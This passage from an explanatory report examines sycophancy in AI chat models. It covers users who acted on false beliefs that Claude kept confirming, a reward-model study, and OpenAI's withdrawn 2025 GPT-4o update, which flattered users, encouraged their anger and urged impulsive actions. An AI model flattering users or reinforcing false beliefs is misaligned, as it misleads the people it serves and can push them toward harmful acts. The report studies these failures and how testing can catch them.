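In the clearest cases of regret, a user sent a particular message and often regretted it at once, which doesn't look much like accumulation. Waiting a day or asking a friend to read the draft might have stopped them from sending it. The cases involving false beliefs look more like accumulation, because users often built on each confirmation from Claude and their claims became more elaborate. But most users who acted on these beliefs still held them and expressed no regret. An outside observer may be confident that the result was bad, but the person who approved the steps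 did not later object.

Training on users' ratings might make such conversations more common, depending on how developers use the ratings. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. The share of harmful answers changed little. So the reward model didn't simply copy the preference in users' ratings, but it didn't correct for it either.

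### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and started restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and the addition of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

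Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the gap by 0.4 in the flattering answer's favour. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.6, and any two leave it ahead by 0.2. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. A developer who tested the changes separately, or even in pairs, would still see the honest answer ahead.

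This is the closest real case to approved acts adding up to an unwanted result. OpenAI had judged the changes individually, and it rejected their combined result. But these were changes to a training process, not actions by an AI agent, and OpenAI combined them before the release, so it had a chance to judge them together.

OpenAI's tests missed the combined model's sycophancy. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. A direct test for sycophancy, or more attention to the testers' doubts, might have stopped the release.

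User approval contributed both as a reward during training and as a reason to release the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated flattering answers highly even though the answers made them less willing to repair a conflict. But the statement doesn't prove that the users who liked the update later regretted using it, because the people who objected may have been different users or OpenAI's own staff.

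The account also leaves the cause uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each change "may have" contributed. It didn't publish the ratings or results from versions of the model with one change removed. If a version without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward had behaved normally, that reward would be mostly to blame, and the combination of changes less so.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would let testers' doubts block a release even when users' ratings are good.
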